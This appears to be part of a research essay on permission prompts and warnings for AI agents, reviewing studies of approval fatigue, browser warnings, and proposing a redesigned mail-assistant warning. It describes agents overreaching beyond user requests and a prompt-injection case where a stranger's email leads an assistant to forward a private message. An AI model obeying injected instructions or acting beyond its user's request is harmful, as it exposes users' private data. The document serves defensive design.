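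Many users no longer see the requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and the 97% excludes requests that were never shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking set-up script also approves whatever code it contains.

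People do better with fewer and plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as purchases and messages. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second let a model decide, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

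The rules gave the weakest protection. People who set them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually approved the requests that followed. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in their group.

Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's study had only 18 requests, which described actions in plain language. More than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, far more than in ordinary use, which probably kept people alert. The agent also overreached on its own, with no attacker trying to make its actions look normal.

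### What developers check

Developers who use coding agents say they vary how closely they check the agents' actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Their decisions about an action depended on how risky it was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Time pressure also affected how much they checked. The researchers conclude that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. These findings are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people may be less careful than they think.

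More checking doesn't necessarily help if people check the wrong thing. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. An attacker could add code that leaves every test passing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in hidden ways. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident, and some participants misread visible evidence of a defect. The defects weren't attacks, but a successful injection would usually be hidden in the same way.

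All these studies treat developers as *users* of agents. Nobody appears to have studied whether the people who build products on language models know about prompt injection, or whether a warning changes what they build. David C's remark that many security professionals mistake prompt injection for SQL injection is an informed observation, but nobody seems to have measured how common the mistake is.

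### What browser warnings achieved

Web browsers have warned people about dangerous pages for much longer, and the evidence on those warnings is better. Security experts widely believed that users ignored them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the page, across more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

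| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings in five of the six categories. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, often above 50%. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's paid testers may have felt the same, in which case people working on their own code would refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

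False alarms probably explain much of the difference between the kinds of warning. The list of malicious and fake sites was almost always right, but many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes by a site's owner. Chrome users dismissed the most common SSL error more often and faster than the others, which fits the theory that people tire of warnings they see a lot.

The 37-point gap between click-through rates for Firefox's and Chrome's SSL warnings is partly due to how repeat visits were counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who avoids one suspicious site and visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites with no option to continue, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

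Later work showed that design still mattered. Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning with visual cues that steered people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, this raised the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released the new design to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. The increase doesn't mean that more people understood the risk, but leaving a dangerous page protects users whether or not they understand it.

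Vendors of AI agents can't expect results as good as these. A browser can check a page against a list of known bad sites, but no such list covers every hostile email. Users also lose little by leaving a web page, whereas refusing an agent's action may leave their job unfinished.

### Rewriting a notice for a mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant shows this notice once, when the user connects her mailbox:

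> AI can make mistakes and may encounter malicious content. Please review its actions carefully. Learn more.

She then asks for a summary of the morning's messages, and a stranger's email makes the assistant try to forward a private one. Blocking all sending would be safest, but if she wants the assistant to be able to send mail, the vendor could replace the notice with this one:

> **Forward "Draft contract" to someone new?**
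> This message from your lawyer would go to an address you have never written to. The assistant has just read an email from a person who is not in your contacts. You asked it to summarise your messages.
> **[Don't send]**  [Send anyway]

The warning appears just before the user sends a message. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only 24% of the participants who got a static disclaimer said they noticed it. A small field study of browser users also supports this timing. It tested an add-on that offered help just as people were about to enter a password on an insecure page, and the 31 participants logged in on such pages significantly less often.

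An effective warning appears rarely. If the assistant sends 20 messages a day and asks about every one, the user answers 7,300 requests a year. If one of them is an attack, she has learned from the others to press "Send". The vendor could therefore show the warning only when the assistant tries to send something after reading a stranger's message. A narrower rule, such as asking only about new addresses, would miss the attack in which OpenAI's test agent sent the user's resignation to her chief executive.

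**The warning names the message and where it would go.** A user can recognise a contract from her lawyer at a glance, but she can't follow advice to "review actions carefully" if she doesn't know which action to review. Chrome's SSL warning described the specific error in its main text, and click-through rates varied from 57% to 82% depending on the error. Firefox left the details for a later dialog, where the type of error made little difference.

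The notice has no "Learn more" link. People clicked the "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, so the notice itself has to contain everything the user needs to decide.

**The notice reminds her what she asked for.** Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The assistant has permission to forward mail, so a request that mentioned only the permission would look normal. Ordinary code, not the assistant, should fill in this line and the rest of the notice so an attacker can't influence the wording.

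The warning makes the safe choice prominent, as Chrome's redesign did. The user also loses very little by choosing "Don't send", because she still gets her summary. A second "Are you sure?" would probably add nothing, since people dismissed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one.

The new notice also leaves out any assurance that the vendor is protecting her, because the participants who missed attacks tended to take warnings as a sign of safety.

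Most of this evidence comes from web browsers, coding agents or simulated tasks, and nobody has tested the combination on people using their own mail. A vendor could test it by sending a harmless planted attack to users who had agreed to take part, showing half of them the old notice and half the new one, and counting the messages sent from each mailbox. It would also have to count the legitimate messages that people refused to send, because a notice that scared people out of sending any mail would stop every attack too.
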